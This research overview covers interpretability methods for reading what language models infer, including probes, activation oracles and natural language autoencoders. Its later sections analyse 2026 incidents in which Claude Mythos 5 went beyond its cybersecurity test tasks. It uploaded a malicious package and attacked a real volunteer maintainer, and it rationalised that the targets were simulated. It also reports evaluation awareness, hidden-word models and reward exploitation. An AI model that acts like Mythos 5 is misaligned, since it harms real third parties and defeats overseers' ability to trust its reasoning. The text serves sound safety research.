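For the Icelandic report, a researcher who wants a probe for news against fiction could proceed as follows:

1. Write at least ten news framings and ten fiction framings, varied in length and layout. Some should name a source, and others should only imply one. Combine every news framing with every fiction framing.
2. Put the same 50 texts in all of them, including sober and absurd ones. Check that the texts are identical down to the line endings.
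3. Record activations only from the words of the text, so that the probe can't read the framing's own words directly.
4. Choose the layer on one set of framings and keep it fixed for the rest. Test on framings that the probe has never seen, and on unframed documents of known origin.
5. Build scrambled directions from the same pairs, at least 200 of them, and report their average and spread next to the real score.
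6. Train a word-count classifier on the test documents. If it does as well as the probe, replace them with harder ones, such as newspaper pages from novels.
7. Report the score for every pair of framings, the layers and words used, and the exact prompts. An average alone would hide a disagreement between framings.

Ten framings of each kind are a starting point, and the spread of the 100 scores will show whether they are enough. Averaging the directions may also give a better probe than any one of them, since the average should keep what all the framings share while their differences partly cancel out. The averaged probe would need its own test on held-out framings.

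### How far this carries to genre and truth probes

The same method produces truth probes, genre probes and directions for refusing harmful requests, so the dependence on framing could affect all of them. For refusal, Noël found that word counts separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.993, the same as for tests. Across 11 combinations of a model and a concept (evaluation awareness or refusal), the real direction beat the scrambled ones by two standard deviations in only three.

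Truth probes are less likely to rely on particular words. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, the same words appear in true and false sentences, so counting words does little to tell them apart. However, Poulis and colleagues found that adding a question to the prompt changed the truth direction a great deal, so truth probes also depend on wording.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested how linear probes handle changes in style, medical specialty and question collection, one at a time. They rewrote 500 medical exam questions in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang, each with a right and a wrong answer. Probes trained on the textbook version lost about 0.10 of AUROC on the other styles and 0.03 on medical specialties they hadn't seen. On two other exam collections,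 they lost 0.12 and 0.21. The researchers also rewrote questions from one collection in the style of the other and found that style didn't explain the loss, so something else about the collection matters, perhaps how its wrong answers were written. The comparison slightly understates the effect of style relative to that of collection, because the researchers chose the best layer separately for each style but kept one layer for the other collections.

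Separating the inferred situation from the wording is hardest for genre probes, because wording is part of what makes a text news or fiction. A model should use wording as evidence of genre, so a probe that ignored it would be wrong about what the model inferred. The useful test is a text whose wording and source suggest different genres. If the Icelandic report keeps its newspaper prose but appears as a chapter of a novel, a probe for wording will still classify it as news. A probe for the inferred situation should move towards fiction when the model's continuation does, for example by introducing a character who is reading the report over breakfast.

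## Translating activations into sentences

A probe that separates news from fiction will score the Icelandic report as one or the other, even if the model has taken it for a translation exercise. A written description of the activation could mention a translation exercise even if no researcher had thought of that possibility, because it isn't limited to a fixed list of answers.

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turned activations from five of these conversations into text. The language of the reply appeared in these descriptions well before the model used it. The descriptions also suggested that the model took the user for a native speaker of that language, which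 researchers would probably not have thought to train a probe for. The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

### Asking questions about an activation

*LatentQA* is the task of answering ordinary questions about a model's activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced it in 2024 along with a training method. They gave an assistant an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then trained a second model to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations, using the instruction to determine the correct answers.

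In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model, which they call an *activation oracle*, on a wider mix of about a million examples. These included LatentQA questions, yes/no questions about a text (such as whether its sentiment is positive), and questions asking for the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. The researchers warn that oracles often guess and don't express uncertainty.

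Asking an oracle also has the same weakness as asking the model directly, because the question suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings moved their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. If a researcher asks whether the Icelandic report is fiction, an oracle can answer with a plausible "yes" without using any information from the activation.

### The autoencoder, step by step

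A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation without being asked a question. It consists of two models, a verbaliser that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the target model, the one under study. Training repeats five steps:

1. Run the target model on a text and record one activation, h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Scale it to length 1.
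2. Insert h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a word. The verbaliser writes a description, z, of four or five short passages.
3. Give z, and nothing else, to the reconstructor, which outputs its estimate of the activation, ĥ.
4. Compute the reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the loss. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions of each activation, and make the ones with the lowest loss more likely.

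Starting from plain copies fails because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. Before starting the five steps, they trained both models on these summaries, each paired with the activation from the end of its snippet.

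They report the share of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many texts. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

The loss doesn't reward a description for being true or readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

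### Descriptions of documents and their authors

In one published example, Claude Opus 4.6 had read "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and was about to write the second line. The description of its activation at the line break included "Informal, playful poetry collection format" and "Fragmentary amateur content with varied topics", and mentioned "rabbit", the word the model then used as its rhyme. The description therefore indicated the kind of document and the kind of author, which a researcher would want to know about the Icelandic report.

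For a question from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, one description included "Indian chemistry exam format (likely ICSE/JEE 2023)". The researchers did not count this as awareness of being evaluated, because an exam for students is not a test of an AI. A probe trained to distinguish tests from real use might not separate student exams from tests of an AI.

The descriptions mention genre partly because the instructions for the summaries used at the start of training listed "Domain/genre signals" among the features to consider. A description that names a genre is therefore weak evidence that genre mattered much in the model's processing at that point.

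In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested such descriptions against known answers. They used blog posts by writers in three age groups, prose from three eras between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by speakers of nine native languages. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age, era or language, giving it either the text or descriptions of a few of its own activations on that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. The activations evidently held information about the writers that the model did not use when answering from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the descriptions are more useful for learning what Qwen inferred than for learning who wrote a text.

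### Checking evaluation awareness without ground truth

Researchers can't directly verify whether Claude believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should raise or lower that belief and checked whether descriptions of its activations changed too. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 random words of the response. A grader model marked the transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

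They first compared tests with real use. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% on real Claude.ai conversations. Of 50 real Claude Code sessions, two were marked, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

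They then had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. One GPQA question became a message from a chemist who had just run an experiment. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were within noise.

Both results could also come from a verbaliser that recovers the text and recognises benchmarks by itself. A third check is harder to explain that way. The researchers used a direction computed from contrasting prompts to push Claude's activations towards or away from "this is a test". The rate changed as expected on all six evaluations they tried, including on exam questions where Claude never mentioned a test.

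The rates are useful for comparisons but are not probabilities. If the grader wrongly marked 0.1% of descriptions, independently, the rule "any of 50" would wrongly mark 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts. Sampling also misses cases. On a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the rate was lower than the rate at which Claude openly mentioned a test, because the 50 sampled words were a small part of a response thousands of words long. The same limits apply to autoencoder readings of the 2026 incident transcripts.

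### Editing a description and steering with it

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should change what the model does. In the couplet example, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two outputs, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

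h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The parameter α sets the steering strength. At 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The researchers say that steering succeeded only about half the time and that some completions were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier work had located the rhyme plan.

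One objection is that the reconstructor may supply a "mouse" direction, which would make the model write about mice even if the original description were wrong. A second experiment partly answers this. The system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't add the word "odd". The behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

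For the Icelandic report, a researcher could change "wire report" to "satirical column" in the description, steer the model with the resulting difference in activations, and see whether the continuation turns to jokes. Because such steering works about half the time, a failure would be only weak evidence against the description.

### Invented details

The description of the couplet also quoted lines about a white jacket and painting in the summer, which were not in the prompt. Such *confabulation* is common. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had one judge model check each claim against the source text. Another judge model used only the description to answer questions about features of the text such as topic, sentiment and tense. The table shows their results for four autoencoders that Anthropic released.

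| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

Most claims in the descriptions were unsupported, but the descriptions as a whole were informative because the false details usually fit the theme of the text. For example, after a text giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description included the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". Both names were wrong, but they fit a text that gives a person's real name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations.

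In three autoencoders that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, unsupported claims and badly written passages increased as reconstruction improved. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction criterion is flawed, since a sentence can pick out the right activation and still describe it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test by Slava Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently. His descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

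The starting summaries also matter. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which training started from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one that started normally. But only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one, which had itself fallen from 21% at the start of training. The experiment used a small model and little training data. Even so, a high share of variance explained is not evidence that the claims are true.

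Descriptions also depend on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Autoencoders trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned this motive, while those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through produced descriptions that mentioned only particular habits.

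Longer training can make descriptions less useful for identifying the situation a model has inferred. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, descriptions became better at revealing a text's historical period over the first 100 rounds of training and then got worse, even though reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims for 50 rounds at the end of training made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

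### Whose guess is it?

The verbaliser is also a language model, so it could recover the words of the Icelandic report from the activation, infer from them that the report is satire, and describe it that way. The description would look the same if the target model had inferred satire. *Privileged information* is information about the target model that can be obtained from its activations but not from its input text.

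Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that popular benchmarks don't test for such information. One task uses a text that mentions a country and asks for the country's currency. Across six such tasks, a Llama model trained on LatentQA and given activations averaged 64%, as did an ordinary copy of Llama given only the text.

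They then trained target models on biographies of invented people, so that the target had learned facts the verbaliser had not. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, the verbaliser gave the right country of origin 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3% of the time. With invented countries, foods and sports, it scored zero on every question. In a reversed test, they taught the invented facts only to the verbaliser. The target had not learned these facts, so the verbaliser should have scored zero, but it answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question.

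These experiments used 8-billion-parameter models and came before autoencoders. Later oracles did somewhat better. On shuffled facts of the same kind, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues raised accuracy from about 5% to 14% in open models and reached 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic reports that auditors found the score-exploiting model's hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and under 3% of the time without one. But that autoencoder started as a copy of the model that had learned the motive, so the verbaliser had the knowledge in its own weights.

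The most relevant test for inferred situations comes from Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), whose work also appeared as *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. They wrote 25 problems in two versions, one complete and one missing a needed figure. From the target model's reasoning they collected 54 short passages that gave no clue to which version they came from, such as "No, because it's a". They then gave the oracle activations for the same words after each version. It gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing. The oracle's answers apparently depended on the words rather than the situation, although those activations may not have encoded that a figure was missing.

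Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think that some failures come from the scoring. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, so their accuracy on one task about flattering the user was 0.50, but the AUROC of the gap between "Yes" and "No" was 0.83. Scoring by this gap helps more with yes/no questions than with open ones.

Training an oracle on the model under study can also make it less accurate. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide a word such as "leaf". In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. Probes could still find the word inside those oracles, so the oracles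 had the information but didn't report it. If this extends beyond five hidden words in one small model, an oracle might fail to report whatever its target always assumes, such as that every prompt is a test.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Letting the agent use oracles, autoencoders or sparse autoencoder features made it no more accurate than reading the transcript did. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

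### Describing the Icelandic report

These results suggest a procedure:

1. Describe the activations at the last ten words of the report, ten times each, and count how many descriptions mention news, fiction, satire or a test. Ignore names, dates and quotations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring at several words were more often true.
2. Have a copy of the target model write a description from the text alone. If it matches, the activations have added nothing.
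3. Put the report under a newspaper's name and then in a novel, and describe only activations from the report's own words. As the words are identical, any consistent difference must come from what the model carried over from the heading.
4. Run the verbaliser on activations from an unrelated report. With an oracle, also ask the question with no activations. In one of Jakkli and colleagues' tests, on topics censored in China, an oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them.
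5. Confirm the result with a probe, an edit to the prompt or steering.

Repetition is useful but not independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations overlap and the same verbaliser can repeat a mistake. Bauer and colleagues measured how much agreement helps for oracles on a secret-word task. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, which happened in 19.4% of cases, the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time.

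Step 3 could also use the difference between the two sets of activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) described the differences between secret-keeping models and their originals, and recovered the hidden word for most of the secret-keeping models. Nobody appears to have tried this with two framings of one text.

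The difference in step 3 may not reflect what the target model inferred, because the verbaliser could have found the heading in the activation and drawn its own conclusion. The most informative prompts are therefore those where the heading and the target model's behaviour disagree. For example, if the report appears under "Chapter Three" but the model continues it with a central bank statement and tomorrow's exchange rates, a description that mentions a wire report would match the model's behaviour, while one that mentions a novel might reflect only the heading.

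## Did Claude believe it was in a simulation? A case in which the readings disagreed

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in the records of its own security tests in which Claude models had acted on systems that belonged to real outsiders. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of data hidden on a fictional company's computers. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. Anthropic then had to find out whether the models had believed they were in a simulation or had realized the systems were real and carried on.

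### A claim about belief, withdrawn

Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that the models had believed the systems they reached were part of the simulation. The evidence was mainly their chains of thought. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, uploaded a malicious package to a public registry of Python software. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it could reach was simulated, because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities that had issued the security certificates and because the systems gave the date as 2026, which was correct. Anthropic called the models' belief arguably reasonable and the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

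In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

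### The same evidence, in and out of context

An agent such as Mythos 5 works in a loop. It reasons, sends a command to a tool, reads the output and reasons again. Anthropic checked how the model's reasoning treated each output. In three cases, or 1.1%, it clearly took the output as a sign of the real internet. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it didn't address the question. (Three cases are 1.1% of about 270, so the count evidently covers only part of a run of 1,881 actions.)

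Anthropic then showed each output on its own to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real one. The model could therefore recognise the signs, but something about the context stopped it from doing so during the run.

Some of that gap is legitimate. The copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore, although leaving out the 27% raises the share only from 1.1% to about 1.5%. The copies also hadn't read the prompt, which said that the environment was a simulation. Designers of security exercises often include realistic details, so a model that follows Bayes' rule should need a lot of evidence to reject that statement.

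But Mythos 5 had a lot of evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 for a simulation, and that each realistic output is 1.5 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Twelve such outputs multiply the odds of the real internet by 1.5¹², or about 130, which makes it slightly more likely than a simulation. The calculation's weakness is that it treats the outputs as independent. In a single thorough imitation of the internet, every output would look real for the same reason, so the twelfth would add little evidence to the first eleven.

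The results were less one-sided for the internal research model, an unreleased model of roughly the same ability. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. In its reasoning during that stretch, it treated 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that judged each piece alone treated 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed the stretch, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

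### Interrupting the run with questions

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging this possibility peaked at about 88% shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, around action 70. It stayed near 60% until action 170, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the model published the package around action 1,400.

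The answers also jumped when the environment had not changed. When a run grows too long, the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that, a step called *compaction*. After the first compaction, admissions fell to almost nothing. After the second, they rose to about 40% and then settled around 30%. Since the reading moved this much when the model's notes were rewritten, it at least partly measures the content of the notes.

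Admissions of possible harm also depended on who would see the answer, rising from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described its question as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with humans. The promise of privacy may instead have prompted the admissions by implying that there was something to confess. The comparison therefore shows that the audience affects the answer, but not which answer is closer to what the model had inferred. The rate was 13% just after a dangerous action and 17% after other actions, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion.

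When the model admitted some risk, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model took the admission back and said that the environment was certainly simulated. In 7%, it stopped or reduced what it was doing. In one exchange, the model put the chance of a real target at 5%, but when challenged, it called that "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less.

Anthropic's argument that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report is slightly too strong. A model that has not settled on an estimate can give a different one each time without hiding anything, just as a model can seem to have picked a secret number in a game when it hasn't. The direction of the change is better evidence of dishonesty. A challenge should make an honest estimator reconsider the risk, but here the risk the model reported mostly disappeared.

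### Looking inside

Anthropic used two tools to study the model's activations. One, the *template lens*, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in ordinary text. If an activation resembles those that come before "perhaps", the model may be encoding doubt that it doesn't write down. In sentences that called the environment simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched control sentences, although the text contained no hedging.

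The other tool was a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions. The model called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder described something as real, although the surrounding text contained no doubts about the simulation. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, but the autoencoder wrote that a real one had loaded.

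Anthropic considers both results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubt. Autoencoders invent details, and the lens scores only single words. "A real checkout page loaded" could simply mean that the page worked. The verbaliser also receives one activation without the long argument that led up to it, so it may judge for itself that the page is real, as a fresh copy might if shown a single output. The 19% also needs a baseline, such as the rate of "real" descriptions in an exercise that truly was sealed.

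The autoencoder's descriptions also showed signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which the model called its actions harmless. Some descriptions had the model "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may be a fair summary of the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated.

### Changing the evidence and running the model again

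All these readings record what accompanies an action, but *resampling* can test what causes it. A researcher edits the transcript before a chosen point and has the model continue from that point many times. Comparing these runs with runs from the unedited transcript shows the effect of the edit, because everything else before that point is the same.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic proceeded as follows:

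1. It chose two points, action 58, where the model was looking at what it could reach, and action 67, where it was about to commit to the upload.
2. It changed the preceding turn or inserted a new one, adding details such as certificate information that made the system look either real or fake.
3. It sampled five turns from each version, with another Claude model writing the tool outputs.
4. A grader model marked whether each continuation said that the target might be real and whether the model took the action in question.

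At action 67, signs of a real system raised the share of continuations that described the target as possibly real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model went ahead stayed at about 45%. Signs of a fake system almost eliminated these descriptions and also didn't change how often the model went ahead. At action 58, the model acted in roughly 74% to 89% of continuations, and the edits again had no clear effect.

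The 88% is the share of continuations that raised the possibility of a real target, often as a hedge, not the probability the model gave to one. A model that thought the chance had risen from 2% to 20% could produce the same result. So the experiment shows that a moderate rise in stated doubt doesn't deter Mythos 5, but it doesn't show what a large rise would do. The fake evidence also tests whether unspoken doubts were holding the model back. If they were, reassurance should have made it act more often, and its 45% rate of acting left plenty of room for an increase.

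Anthropic then tried to make the model nearly certain that the host was real, by adding a line to the tool output stating that it was live on the public internet and was not an emulation or a replica. After reading this line, the model never went ahead by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

Another test concerned the task's limits rather than whether the target was real. Anthropic inserted a message from the user saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without this reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% when one of its own turns came in between, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. Anthropic calls this decline a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth.

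Resampling can introduce its own errors, because invented tool outputs may not look like those of the original environment. The edited transcript also still contains the model's earlier actions, which may make the model more likely to continue them. To find out whether the model would have begun acting this way in the first place, a researcher has to simulate the whole task from the beginning.

### Two models that differed from Mythos 5

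The internal research model eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point for up to ten actions, with various edits. A *prefill* is text that the researcher writes as the start of the model's reasoning.

| Change before resampling | Runs in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details made to look fake | 0% |
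| Neutral prefill | 14% |
| Prefill saying the environment is simulated | 0% |
| Prefill saying the situation is real | 100% |

This model acted in line with its stated view, backing off when it reasoned that the situation was real and continuing when it reasoned that it was simulated. The original stop was still lucky, because the evidence alone rarely led the model to conclude that the situation was real. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances are strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

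The contrast with Mythos 5 is slightly weaker than it looks. A prefill puts a firm conclusion in the model's own voice, whereas the certificate edits only gave Mythos 5 something to interpret. Mythos 5 also abandoned its route when the evidence was unambiguous. A clearer difference is that the research model tested at length whether its internet was real, which Mythos 5 never did systematically. The research model also seemed hesitant to act on systems that might be real. When Anthropic reran it with an instruction saying it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it always quit within four turns of losing its original target. Anthropic reports no such test on Mythos 5.

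A probe that perfectly detected whether Claude Opus 4.7 believed its situation was real or simulated could still have failed to predict what it would do. Asked whether its target was a real company, the model said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system, usually because it assumed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. A registration record showing an established business hardly changed how often it acted on the target (69% without the record, 67% with it). A banner denying permission cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading that changed nothing. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

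### The UK institute's investigation of its own incident

In July 2026, Mythos 5 also acted against real people during a UK AI Security Institute test that deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a volunteer maintainer. The institute was more cautious about what the model believed than Anthropic had been in July. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's August statement that the evidence on whether the agent thought it was in a fictional test "presents a mixed picture".

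In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported experiments much like Anthropic's. They edited the compaction summary that the model had been working from when it was about to submit the malicious code. The original summary called the people involved "personas", which they replaced with neutral wording in every version. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the accounts did not appear in the task and that the consequences would fall on real people. From each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tool outputs or asked it directly about the maintainer.

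After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its behaviour didn't change, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 clarifications in place. When the researchers also added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 30%).

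Anthropic's single line stopped Mythos 5's original plan, whereas 16 clarifications did not, probably because of where they appeared in the context. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output and sampled only a few turns, while the clarifications were in a summary that was further back with every turn. Anthropic's scope reminder lost more than half of its effect within three turns, so a statement's distance from the decision seems to matter a great deal.

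The institute also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn of the 25 runs with all the clarifications. As the attack went on, the model more often answered that the maintainer was simulated. Claude Opus 5, acting as a judge, reviewed what the model had seen in those runs and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, no net evidence in six, and evidence for a link in one. The drift in Anthropic's transcript had appeared again in a different incident, and this time the researchers had checked that new evidence did not explain it.

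Järviniemi and colleagues then catalogued 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 cited the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant, which are equally likely if a human maintainer uses one. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. Every invalid argument on the list favoured a simulation. This finding is a little weaker because the researchers built the list from answers they had already seen. They also knew that the maintainer was real, so bad arguments for the right conclusion may have been harder to notice.

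When the models were asked whether the maintainer was real, only three of the seven showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. When they were asked whether a real person would be harmed, six did. The size of the disagreement between the two methods therefore depends on how the question is worded.

Every replay in both investigations was a simulation. If a model suspected this, its harmful actions would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis for this reason. In just 9% of the replays, Mythos 5 considered that its tool outputs might be simulated, so the objection is weaker in its case.

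### Four explanations

Both investigations leave at least four explanations of what Mythos 5 was doing.

| Explanation | What fits | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere error: it took the target to be simulated | Its reasoning nearly always said so, and a plain statement that the host was real ended the original plan | Hints of reality raised its doubts without reducing its actions |
| Motivated reasoning: it read the evidence so that it could continue | Fresh copies read the same outputs as real, and the invalid arguments all favoured continuing | It continued in set-ups where, when asked, it said real people would be harmed |
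| Indifference: the question didn't affect its choices | Neither real nor fake evidence changed the action rate | The plain statement did change it, and 22% of runs then looked for a simulated route |
| Momentum: it continued because it had already started | A scope reminder faded within three turns | Most other models stopped more often at the same point in the same transcript |

Sincere error is a weak explanation on its own, because an honestly mistaken model that was concerned about harm should have acted less often as its doubts grew. Pure indifference does not fit the plain statement. An intermediate explanation, which Anthropic calls recklessness, is that the model cares whether its target is real but stops only when it is nearly certain that it is. Anthropic found five cases that look like indifference, in which Mythos 5 noted that its next step would work in a real or a simulated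 environment, but none occurred while it was weighing a harmful action.

Motivated reasoning and momentum are harder to separate, because both predict that the model will defend a course it has started. The comparison with fresh copies doesn't help, since the copies had neither a goal to defend nor a history of actions. Anthropic got some evidence by having nine models continue from action 67 of the Mythos 5 transcript. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 never proceeded on the next turn, and most of the others held back 53% to 67% of the time, but Mythos 5 held back only about 23% of the time. All nine models had the same history in the transcript, so that history alone can't explain the difference, although a model may treat another model's actions differently from its own.

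A researcher could test this better by reversing the direction, writing a transcript in which Mythos 5 has been declining to act on doubtful targets and then adding weak evidence that the next target is simulated. Mythos 5 should keep declining if momentum explains its behavior, but use the evidence to justify going ahead if motivated reasoning does.

Motivated reasoning can still produce a view that the model sincerely holds. The evidence that the reasoning was biased is fairly strong, since it comes from two incidents and several designs. The evidence that the view was insincere consists mostly of the private-note comparison and the readings from activations, all of which could also be explained if the model was sincere. The best-supported account is that Mythos 5 read the evidence with a bias towards continuing and set a very high bar for stopping. It remains unclear whether it also encoded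 that the target was real while writing that it wasn't.

### Which method to trust most

Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about resampling and activation readings, which depend on details of the set-up and can be interpreted in more ways.

One objection is that the July error came from trusting the chain of thought. Experience with a method also doesn't show that it is accurate. Both of the favoured methods require the model to know why it acted and to report it honestly, which fails when its reasoning is biased. As a measure of the damage, a monitoring system at Anthropic flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the model's reasoning was included and about 50% when it was removed.

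The ranking is partly justified. The researchers found the claim to test in the chain of thought, and Järviniemi and colleagues doubt that they could have understood their incident without it. Activation readings would have been a poor replacement because autoencoders often produce invented details. However, Anthropic also writes that it has the most confidence in grader results that compare conditions, such as the resampling experiments, because a badly calibrated grader affects both conditions alike. This is hard to reconcile with ranking resampling below the chain of thought.

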